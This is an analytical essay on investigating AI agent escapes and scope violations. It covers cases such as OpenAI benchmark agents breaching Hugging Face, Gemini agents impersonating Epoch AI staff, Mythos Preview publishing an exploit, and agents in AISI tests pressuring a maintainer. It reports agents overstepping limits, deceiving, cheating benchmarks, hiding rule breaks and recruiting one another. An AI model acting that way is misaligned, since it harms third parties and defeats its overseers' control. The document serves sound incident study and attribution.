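OpenAI's access logs and the stolen Hugging Face credentials linked the attack to OpenAI. The logs connected an alert on its package server to the ExploitGym evaluation, and OpenAI matched the credentials on 20 July. The credentials tied the attack to agents in OpenAI's environment, but alone they could not have shown whether an agent or an employee using the same machines was responsible.

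OpenAI could identify the model from its own records of which model it had assigned to each run, but Hugging Face had no equivalent records. Two models in the same harness may send identical commands, and an unreleased model has no public track record for outsiders to compare it with.

The transcripts showed why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read them without redactions. Their joint report describes what an agent typically did, from finding the unsanctioned message board to joining the attack, and gives the agents' reasoning at each stage. An investigator can search such transcripts for a person's order to attack Hugging Face, or for outside text that suggested it. The reviewers instead describe agents recruiting one another. Their report mainly covers 7 to 13 July and leaves out how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, so we have mostly OpenAI's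 own account of how it traced an alert to its agents.

A developer that has the records may not read them promptly. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were running the attack. During that week, the victim knew more about the intrusion than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had records that could identify the attacker.

Even with complete records, an incident involving an AI model may not fit the standard schemes for describing intrusions. Elastic used the Diamond Model, which describes every intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. It listed OpenAI's models as the adversary and OpenAI as one of the victims, because the agents had exploited its systems too. That is defensible, but the scheme has no category for the party that set up the test and loosened the models' refusals, so a reader who saw only the diagram would think of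 OpenAI mainly as a victim.

Volunteers who trace agents across public websites face the same limits as Hugging Face did. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described the thousands of agents on a German programming wiki as "believed to be OpenAI's". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports 15,000 to 18,000 edits by these agents and says that OpenAI acknowledged the event as a misalignment incident, which strengthened the attribution. Other sightings have had no such confirmation. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a 14 October report on what may be agents searching historical newspapers in five archives, marked "Model and operator unknown." Another report from the same day names the models involved, including Grok 4.5 and GLM 5.2, but it concerns runs of public benchmarks, where it is presumably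 easier to identify the model being tested.

### GTG-1002, where people gave the orders

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a case in which people directed the AI from the start. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. Its members chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were carrying out defensive tests.

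Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting to attack and to decide which data to take. Claude also overstated its results, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

An organisation under attack would have seen a fast, persistent intruder that mixed competent moves with odd failures, which is also a fair description of what Hugging Face saw in July 2026. It might in principle have noticed the attack pause while somebody decided whether to continue, but agents also pause for other reasons, such as a provider's request limit or a container reset. Only the prompts clearly showed the difference between the two cases, and Anthropic had those because the group was using its service.

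Critics complained that nobody else could check the report's account. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as addresses and file hashes, which other organisations could look for in their own logs. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get such obedient and capable work out of models that often frustrate everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct the request rate, one of the main signs of automation, in the report's announcement a day after publishing it. It had first claimed thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

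The correction did not resolve the complaint about missing indicators. Without them, possible victims have nothing to check their own logs against, and outsiders have to take the link with China on trust. Rid and Buchanan had argued for publishing such details, partly because outside scrutiny improves attribution. Protecting victims and keeping attackers from learning how they were caught are ordinary reasons to withhold some indicators, but they apply equally to every security firm that publishes them.

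The figure of 80 to 90% also depends on what one counts. If a person names the target in one sentence and the agent then runs two hundred commands, the agent has taken nearly all the actions but had no part in choosing the target. If the critics are right that the AI did far less than Anthropic claimed, then people did more, and the case for calling the campaign human-directed is stronger. There is no serious doubt that people directed the agent. The dispute is about how capable it was and who those people were.

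### Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI

In October 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, caught AI agents targeting it, had time to set a trap and exchanged messages with them, but still couldn't confirm which model it was dealing with. The agents belonged to Trajectory Labs, a research company that was testing how they would respond to an impossible task. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* says the test used 80 agents and asked for the answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist.

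About 40 of the agents began probing Epoch's real website on 20 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. They looked for administrators' credentials and tried more than 200 times to reach the benchmark's evaluation logs. At least one tried to insert commands into the site's database. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy endpoint (an address to which programs send requests), along with a message line on which the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours, the decoy had received 36,411 requests and the message line 487 messages. Some agents signed their messages as real Epoch employees, and others as engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark's data.

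The message line shows that an intruder's own statements are weak evidence of who it is. The agents gave false identities whenever that might help them. If one had written that it was a Google model on a test, Epoch could not have checked that either. The messages were good evidence of persistence and deception, and the decoy's records were evidence of purpose, because something kept asking for data it had no right to. But neither could show whether the agents were in an impossible test or had been sent by a rival organisation that wanted the benchmark's answers.

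The explanation came from Trajectory, which found the activity when it read its agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Trajectory also identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to TecnoAndroid, Epoch said it had not independently verified the model's identity. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* goes further, saying that Epoch was unable to verify it, and suggests describing the agents as using Gemini "according to Trajectory". That wording is right because Trajectory is the only source for the identification, though it has no obvious reason to name the wrong model.

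Google could in principle provide a better check. The agents reached the model through its paid interface, so it should be able to say which model answered Trajectory's requests at the times in question. Epoch had the traffic, Trajectory had the transcripts and Google had the record of which model served the requests. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held all of these records because it both operated the agents and made the model. Punto Informatico reports that Google was informed. If Google publicly confirmed that its logs matched, the identification would be about as strong as such identifications get.

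The two organisations moved the test to a local copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents worked out that they were looking at a copy and found the real site's address. They got past the redirect meant to keep them away, and after Trajectory blocked the addresses they had used, one agent found another. The events of 20 October look like a scope violation, since the agents were allowed to visit Epoch's site to look for answers, but on 23 October they bypassed barriers meant to keep them out. From 26 October Epoch took part knowingly, and its decoy received more than 65,000 further requests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in all and states that the agents accessed no private data.

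Trajectory says it never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. It did tell them never to stop or give up, and how far such a prompt counts as an instruction is a separate question. Trajectory suspended its misalignment tests on 2 November and admitted weaknesses in its procedures, including running the experiment without Epoch's consent.

Investigators should be wary of identifying a model by its behaviour. By November, Trajectory's agents had set up a message board in a shared cache of software packages, as OpenAI's agents had done in the spring and summer. But if Trajectory is right, its agents ran on a model from one of OpenAI's competitors. The habit more likely comes from the agents' surroundings than from a particular model, because a package cache is often the only place where all of them can write.

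### Putting numbers on the clues

Bayes' rule gives a way of combining clues without letting the vivid ones take over. For two rival explanations it says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a clue if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the clue doesn't change the odds.

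Suppose a company has established that an AI agent broke in and wants to know whether the model acted unasked or a person directed it. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If one in twenty such intrusions happens without anyone asking for it, the prior odds that the model acted unasked are 1 to 19.

| Clue | Probability if unasked | Probability if directed | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards (chance that the model acted unasked) |
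|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 19 (5%) |
| Several requests a second | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 19 (5%) |
| Benchmark names in the searches | 60% | 3% | 20 | 20 to 19 (51%) |
| Only benchmark solutions taken, given those names | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 30 to 19 (61%) |

The speed of the attack doesn't help show whether a model acted on its own or a human intruder sent an agent, because agents are fast whoever sends them. Any news story about the attack would probably still lead with its speed. Nearly all the evidence comes from the benchmark names.

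People go wrong on the last row by treating it as independent of the row above. Taken alone, the theft of benchmark solutions and nothing else would be a strong clue that the model acted unasked. Say its probability is 50% if the model acted unasked and 5% if a person directed it, for a ratio of 10. But an intruder that searches for benchmark names, the clue in the row above, is quite likely to take the solutions whether or not a person directed it. Once the search is counted, the theft multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which brings the probability to 61%. An investigator who multiplies the 20 from the row above by the full 10 gets odds of 200 to 19, or 91%.

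The error is larger when clues merely repeat one another. If the same benchmark names also appear in file names and commands, and the investigator counts each appearance as a separate ratio of 20, the three together give odds of 8,000 to 19, or 99.8%. The correct answer is still about 51%, because a program that searches for a name will usually also use it in its commands and files. Tempo, volume and parallel attempts repeat one another in the same way, because all three result from software doing the work.

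A transcript from the laboratory would change the odds much more. Suppose the transcript would contain no request for the attack 95% of the time if the model acted unasked, and 1% of the time if a person directed it. Finding no request would then multiply the odds that the model acted unasked by 95, from 30 to 19 up to 150 to 1, which is a probability of over 99%. This assumes the transcript is complete. If the person who gave the order could have kept it out of the record one time in five, the ratio falls from 95 to less than 5 and the probability to 88%. An investigator who worries about an insider should use something like the lower ratio until other logs have confirmed the transcript.

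The result also depends on the prior odds. The company's own clues would give a probability of 23% with prior odds of 1 to 99, and 88% with prior odds of 1 to 4. Scores on SandboxEscapeBench help a little in choosing the prior odds, because they show whether a model could have managed the technical part. Known cases of models attacking without being asked help more. Few were public when Hugging Face wrote its notice and many more are now, so an investigator today should start with higher odds than one in early July.

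Leaving an explanation off the list amounts to giving it prior odds of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise those odds, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Hugging Face's analysts had good logs and read them well, but the possibilities in their notice didn't include another company's test. More log analysis of the same kind would probably have made them more confident that they were looking for a criminal.

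## Whether the model was told to do it

Many cases fall between a model attacking on a person's orders and a model attacking unasked. For example, a researcher might give an agent a goal that it can reach only by breaking out of its sandbox, or one that it can't reach at all, without mentioning the sandbox in either case. To check a claim that nobody told the model to attack, an investigator has to find out what the agent's instructions required, allowed and prohibited.

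### Degrees of direction

| Degree | What the agent had to go on | What an escape would show |
|---|---|---|
| Order | someone told it to break out | that it can escape, and hardly anything about what it would do unasked |
| Goal that requires escape | a task with no solution inside the sandbox, from someone who knew that | much the same |
| Impossible task | a task with no permitted solution, often with pressure to continue | that it may break limits when it is stuck |
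| Claim of simulation | a statement that nothing in the setting is real | little about how it treats real systems, unless it had seen through the claim |
| Freedom | a task, open tools and no rule about the act | that its own sense of what is acceptable did not stop it |
| Express ban | a rule against the act | that it disregarded or misread a stated limit |

An escape is human-directed if someone told the model to escape or knowingly set a task that required it, as with SandboxEscapeBench. In the other four cases, the escape is model-driven because no person asked for it, although the prompt may have made it much more likely.

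The degrees can overlap. GTG-1002's members combined orders with a false story about defensive testing. Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. That instruction ruled out the honest answer that the task couldn't be done, though it didn't ask the agents to break into anything.

### Where to find the instructions

The system prompt and the task text show whether someone ordered the act, banned it or described the setting as a simulation. They can't show whether the task was impossible, because their author may not have known, so an investigator needs either a working solution or an expert's finding that none exists.

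Tool permissions show which routes the operator left open, and they may contradict the prompt, as they did in Anthropic's three incidents. The prompt in those incidents also described the setting as a simulation, but TechFeed notes that Claude Opus 4.7 continued after concluding that it had probably reached a real system, and the prompt does not excuse what it did after that.

A prohibition can also come partway through a run. Claude Code sometimes warned early versions of Claude Mythos Preview not to work around an obstacle, and they tried anyway. An investigator who read only the opening prompt would wrongly conclude that the model had been allowed to try.

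Other agents can give instructions too. In July, agents that found the unsanctioned message board also found requests already posted there. METR sampled 30 runs and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. Someone reading a single transcript might assume a person wrote such a request, so a verifier has to trace it to its author. As METR understands it, the search for Hugging Face credentials began with the agent that founded the board. On 9 July, that agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's runs on a similar benchmark and asked on the board whether anyone could log in. The next day, another agent found two working credentials online.

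An agent's training affects how it treats such requests. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. METR did not investigate this, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. If training did produce a habit of helping other agents, decisions that people at OpenAI made long before July partly explain what the agents did, even though such a habit is not an order to attack Hugging Face.

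### What Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to do

Press accounts didn't make clear how much of Mythos Preview's escape Anthropic had asked for. The model's system card, a report on its testing that Anthropic published in April 2026, answers most of this question.

The test gave an early version of the model access to a secured sandbox computer that could reach only a few approved services. A simulated user (software playing the part of a person) told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, then emailed the researcher. It also posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites, apparently to prove it had succeeded.

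| Act | Did anyone ask for it? | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the sandbox | yes | order |
| Gaining broad internet access | not explicitly | goal that requires it, at least in part |
| Emailing the researcher | yes | order |
| Publishing the exploit | no | freedom |

The internet access is the hardest to classify. Anthropic introduces it as one of the model's "additional, more concerning actions", which suggests it went beyond the request. But the model had to send a message from a computer with almost no connections, so it needed some way past the restrictions. It needed *broad* access only if none of the approved services could have carried the message.

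The email caused confusion because the sandbox should have prevented it. The model could still have been asked to send it, since such a test asks for something the controls should stop. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, includes the posting of the exploit in its entry but excludes the escape and the email. A report that Mythos Preview escaped unasked is therefore false, although the model did publish its exploit without being asked. Anthropic adds that the model showed no ability in this test to reach its own weights or any internal system.

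### ExploitGym's impossible tasks

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a flag. According to METR, the instructions made clear that only the named flaw counted and that an agent using another method would fail. But the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. This was unintentional, as it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. The agent that founded the message board had one of these tasks. Its flaw affected only output that the program threw away, so it couldn't be used to get the flag. After concluding that the task was impossible, the agent posted a request for ideas.

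These agents were both stuck and under a ban. According to METR, being stuck led to the attack. An agent that can't succeed by the permitted method looks for others, and because the tasks involve existing software, it often thinks of downloading a different version or looking for instructions online. Either idea leads it to the package server, where it may find other agents working on the same problem. OpenAI had asked METR to consider whether the benchmark contributed, and OpenAI stood to benefit if it had. The explanation is still credible, because the agents that started looking for a cheat on the server usually had impossible tasks.

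A faulty benchmark doesn't mean that humans directed the attack, since an agent could have reported that it had found no solution. The ban was also clear enough that the agents put great effort into hiding that they had broken it. It covered other ways of getting the flag, and METR doesn't mention a separate rule about outside companies. But the scope of the task implied that Hugging Face was off limits, and agents often recognised this in their reasoning.

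### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents far more freedom. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It found 19 actions outside the exercise in 10 of the runs. These were scope violations, since no agent broke out of its sandbox.

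In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers and planted instructions for other AI systems to find.

Mythos 5 took all but two of the actions, but most of them came from one agent's sustained effort, so counting runs gives a better comparison. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). Even the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

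Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI says it had not specifically told them to avoid social engineering either, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes AISI's technical report as saying they had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". But according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. Both statements could be true if the prompts differed between runs, or if OpenAI read a general description of the task's scope as a ban. The exact prompt from the GPT-5.6 Sol run would show whether that agent broke a rule.

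Some of the prompts also contained an error that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. The error probably encouraged the behaviour, but it can't fully explain it, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were part of the fiction.

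### From "nobody ordered it" to "it wanted to be free"

Once it is clear that nobody ordered an escape, it is tempting to conclude that the model wanted its freedom. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. No person ordered the escape.
2. If no person ordered an act, the model did it for an aim of its own.
3. The aim that best explains leaving a sandbox is a wish to be outside it.

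For the July attack, the available evidence supports the claim that nobody told the model to escape. That doesn't show that the model wanted to be free, because an agent can choose a forbidden means to an end that somebody assigned. For example, a courier might run a red light to deliver a parcel on time, even though nobody ordered the courier to run it.

Models cheat on assigned tasks often enough that, when an escape helps a model cheat, no other motive is needed to explain it. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every frontier model AISI tested for cheating cheated. METR found cheating in 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

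We can check premise 3 against what the agents did once they were out. OpenAI's agents were online by 9 July and got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, they used their message board mostly to work together on ways to cheat the benchmark. METR had an AI system list the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The system classified 97 as interested in the automated scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. None of the categories was a wish to get away. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but the pattern fits the passages it published.

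Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One went ahead after being given permission on the condition that it accept "permadeath". An agent that wanted to be free would be unlikely to volunteer for that. Mythos Preview got online and then reported to the researcher as requested. Anthropic is fairly confident that in this and similar incidents, the model was trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal.

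However, passing their own tests was not the agents' only aim. An agent that gives up its run so that others can learn something is not helping itself to pass. METR saw agents share discoveries that were of no use for their own task, and 21 of the 100 showed an interest in helping their peers or the group. Another 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, but this was not necessarily a wish for power, since servers and passwords are useful for almost any task. Similarly, Mythos Preview didn't need to publish its exploit to do what the user had asked.

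Models can act on aims that nobody gave them, and a wish to be free could in principle be one of them. Better evidence of such a wish would be an agent that left its sandbox when staying would have served its task better, or that finished its task and then tried to keep running beyond its operator's control.

### Harm and known limits

An agent that copies a company's private code does the same harm whether it was pursuing a good score or trying to escape. An assigned goal is in one way a more worrying explanation than a hidden goal of escaping, because the hidden goal might be limited to one model, while people give agents difficult tasks every day.

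Ignorance of the task's limits doesn't excuse the agents either. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from an account it had found on a hijacked machine, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. These agents could recognise a limit and keep to it, but they rarely did so when it would have stopped the attack. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

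What an agent writes is imperfect evidence of what it knew. Anthropic's researchers also examined the internal activity of early versions of Mythos Preview during incidents in which the model covered its tracks. They found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning left its awareness unclear.

Investigators can grade an incident without determining the model's ultimate goal. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) uses two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and one for what it did to avoid detection. Anthropic calls an act "reckless" when a model appears to ignore obvious or stated safety limits, and says the word is generally not a claim about the model's internal reasoning. In the system card for its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from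 "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### Rerunning the model with one thing changed

Investigators need an experiment, not just a transcript, to tell whether a clearer rule would have prevented an escape. They run the same model many times in a copy of the original setting, change one condition and compare how often the unwanted act occurs.

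| Change | If the act becomes much rarer | If the rate stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Add an express ban | the missing rule was a major cause | the model disregards the rule or doesn't understand it |
| Replace an impossible task with a solvable one | being stuck was a major cause | the model also does it when a permitted route exists |
| Say that outside systems are real | the model had probably taken them for fiction | the belief made little difference |
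| Switch the misuse filters on | the filters prevent the act | the filters miss it |

The last comparison can mislead because filters may stop an attack without making the model less inclined to attempt it. Investigators should therefore count blocked attempts as well as successes.

AISI's prompt error produced a rough version of the solvability test, because some agents thought their task was impossible while others had proper instructions. A comparison between the two groups couldn't be precise, because only ten runs were affected and agents reused one another's accounts. A planned experiment would need more runs and a clean start for each one.

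It would also need enough runs for a result with no violations to be meaningful. AISI's agents went out of bounds in about 8% of runs. If a new prompt changed nothing, 20 reruns would still have an 18% chance of showing no violations, and it would take 36 to bring that chance below 5%. Rarer behaviour requires a much larger sample. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview trying to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses in internal use, and at that rate the same standard would require about 30,000 responses. These attempts were most common when the model lacked access it needed or a fault blocked its work, so investigators could save effort by concentrating on those situations.

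A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Short tests can also miss problems. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, partly by replaying a week of real coding requests from its staff. The most worrying behaviour still appeared only later, partly because it was rare and tended to occur in long sessions.

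Investigators can deal with long sessions by starting the rerun partway through. In outside tests, evaluators gave Mythos Preview a record in which it seemed to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. In the July case, investigators could start some agents with a message board full of requests and others with an empty one, which would show how much the requests mattered.

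### When the model is no longer available

METR had called for experiments like these in July 2026, before its own investigation began. The Decoder reports that METR proposed letting independent researchers run every model involved in a serious incident, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. In the most thorough investigations, developers would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. METR wanted to know whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

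METR's work on the July attack was much narrower and didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have gone further. About 95% of the agents were running an internal model that METR couldn't query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it means nobody can test how the model would have responded to a different prompt.

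METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but results from that model might not apply to the internal one, which OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". Training a new model without the suspect data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because without the original model, researchers couldn't compare the two under the same conditions.

Some comparisons are still possible without the model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, some with solvable tasks and some without. If OpenAI kept the transcripts, investigators could compare how often each group began looking for a way to cheat. They would have to count only what happened before the agents found the message board, because the agents influenced one another after that. Investigators could also search the training data for similar behaviour.

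These records can't show what the internal model would have done if it had been explicitly told not to touch outside systems. But OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and did not say it had deleted it, so it might still be able to restore the model in an isolated environment and test this.

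## How reports overstate, understate or invent escapes

Few people can rerun a model or read its transcripts, so most learn of an escape from a news story. That story is often several retellings removed from anyone who saw the logs, and each retelling can change any of the five claims.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, give a rough idea of how often such errors occur. They collected 253 records of incidents involving AI agents, not only escapes, and compared each with the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually in a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. One was a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster's own investigation attributed to human error.

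Wrong details therefore seem much more common than invented events. But the researchers had already screened out reports that didn't meet their rules, so two in 253 isn't the share of false stories in the press. AI agents also did most of the checking, and the most detailed source could be the company's own account. In those cases, "confirmed" means only that the record matches the company's account, which may be wrong.

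| Claim that goes wrong | What the distorted account does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | denies a barrier that was in force | "every escape of 2026 was a misconfiguration" |
| Crossing | tells a hypothetical as an event | the US Air Force drone of 2023 |
| Actor | blames AI for an ordinary fault, or takes people for agents | the US outages of November 2026; Moltbook |
| Direction | leaves out an instruction | Mythos Preview's escape, which Anthropic had asked for |
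| Description | turns simulated targets into real ones, or gets the dates wrong | GPT-6 Astra in AISI's tests; the "ten-week breach" of Hugging Face |

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 16 November 2026, Microsoft, Workday, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase all had outages. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also stopped nearly all departing flights in the United States for about five hours. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, discussed the outages on Fox News on 16 November, and Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) quotes him at length. He said that the incidents were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack. He then passed on a theory from an unnamed person in the tech industry, who thought programs that write and repair their own code were overwhelming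 older systems.

The headline turned this into a statement that AI "likely caused" the outages. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) more carefully reports that Mullin thought the theory "kind of makes sense" but identified no AI program and offered no technical evidence. The claim came secondhand from one anonymous person, who may never have seen a log from any affected system.

The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports the finding of L3Harris, the contractor that had installed a router at an FAA site in Arkansas. The company said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that this had flooded the network with messages after an upgrade from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, disputes the blame and says the router worked as configured. The two companies have conflicting interests,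 but neither mentions an AI system. JPMorgan's trouble appears to have been a software fault.

Outages may not have been unusually common that week. Rob Karas, an official at the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, compared the week with the previous 52 and found outages "up a little bit", MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports.

None of this rules out that an AI tool had touched some of these systems. But if the theory were right, it would describe the failure of software that its owners had installed on purpose and that had no sandbox to escape from.

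The coverage also contains a smaller, very common error. Outlook India, citing Reuters, wrote that more than 18,000 flights "were cancelled", but the Reuters article in The Straits Times reported that number as disrupted, which includes delays.

### A thought experiment about a drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone assigned to destroy missile sites. He said that the drone had killed its operator in a simulation because the operator sometimes refused it permission to fire. The Society published a summary, and newspapers around the world repeated the story. Within days the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

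A journalist who checked the Society's summary would have found the story there, because the summary reported what Hamilton had said. But it included no sign of a test, such as the software used or someone who had seen the results. Nobody has published a record of the simulation, though a suspicious reader might wonder whether the Air Force had pressed Hamilton to withdraw a true story. The thought experiment may still be a fair warning about badly chosen goals, but it isn't evidence that a drone, even a simulated one, ever did this.

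### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where AI agents would post and people would only watch. Widely shared posts seemed to show agents proposing to talk where people couldn't read their messages. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the site had left its database open. The database listed about 17,000 people behind some 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site also had no way of checking that an "agent" was an AI.

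This doesn't show that people wrote the alarming posts. Each could have come from an agent acting on its own, an agent whose owner told it what to write, or a person. A screenshot looks the same in all three cases, and only the harness's log could distinguish them. In March, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) nevertheless mentioned Moltbook as a precedent for rogue behaviour and described it simply as AI agents chatting with one another.

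Researchers who collect such posts have to filter them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes a classification prompt that gives lower scores to jokes, memes, scams and advertising, and to posts for which another explanation is at least as plausible as scheming. A report that scores below 5 out of 9 doesn't count as an incident, and in doubtful cases the lower score applies. The researchers acknowledge that some fakes may remain, since a filter based on little more than the post itself can catch clumsy fakes but would miss competent ones.

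### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

In September 2026, AISI reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others install, against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. All the targets were simulated, and The Next Web said so in its headline. Without the word "simulated", the headline would have implied that an AI attacked real software projects in nearly a third of its tests.

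The mistake would be easy to make because a month earlier AISI had reported that agents pressured a real software maintainer and sent harmful files to strangers. Someone who vaguely remembers both reports could think the 29.2% refers to the incidents with real victims.

The result still matters even though it came from a simulation. A rate measured over many runs can be better evidence of what a model tends to do than a single real incident, unless the model attacked because it had noticed that the targets were fake. A story can be entirely right about the actor and direction but wrong about the damage.

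### Ten weeks, or three days

A news aggregator reported a "ten-week breach" of Hugging Face, but OpenAI places the agents' access to Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. The figure may come from the roughly ten weeks between 12 May, when the first message was posted on the agents' board, and 20 July, when OpenAI matched the stolen credentials. For most of that time, the trouble was on OpenAI's own package server. The error unfairly makes Hugging Face look as if it missed an intruder for over two months, when it shut the agents out within three days.

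Other accounts understate what happened. The claim that every escape of 2026 came from a misconfiguration fits Anthropic's incidents, in which the connection was open, but not OpenAI's, in which agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. JFrog confirmed that one of those flaws was new to it. An operator who believed the claim would check only the sandbox's settings, but correct settings don't fix unknown flaws.

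Incidents that nobody discloses are missing from the public record entirely. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents from this period, cautions that its sample was limited to incidents that had been disclosed. Published reports can therefore exaggerate individual incidents and still undercount the total.

### ROME, a case with one witness

*Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical paper mostly about how a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an agent for programming and similar tasks. A few paragraphs in its section on safety data describe a security incident. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder.

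The alerts recurred across different runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code. It then saw in the model logs that the agent had started the tool calls responsible. In the most striking instance, the agent opened a tunnel to an outside address, which someone outside could use to get in.

This was a sensible way to investigate, because firewall logs and model logs are separate records. But Alibaba held both and gave readers only a description of them.

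| Claim | What the paper reports | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | acts "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" | the controls in force, and whether they blocked anything |
| Crossing | a tunnel to an outside address, opened and used | the firewall entries, or a record from the other end |
| Actor | alerts that coincide with an agent's tool calls | the transcripts and the name of the model |
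| Direction | no prompt that asked for tunnelling or mining | the prompts and everything else the agent had read |
| Description | computing capacity diverted to mining | how much, for how long and in how many runs |

The paper doesn't make clear which model misbehaved. It attributes the acts to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which suggests the model was ROME. But the passage is in the section on assembling training data and begins with the collection of example runs. The team used several models to produce these runs, and the paper names Claude and a large Qwen model among ROME's teachers. If the acts occurred at that stage, the agent may not have been ROME.

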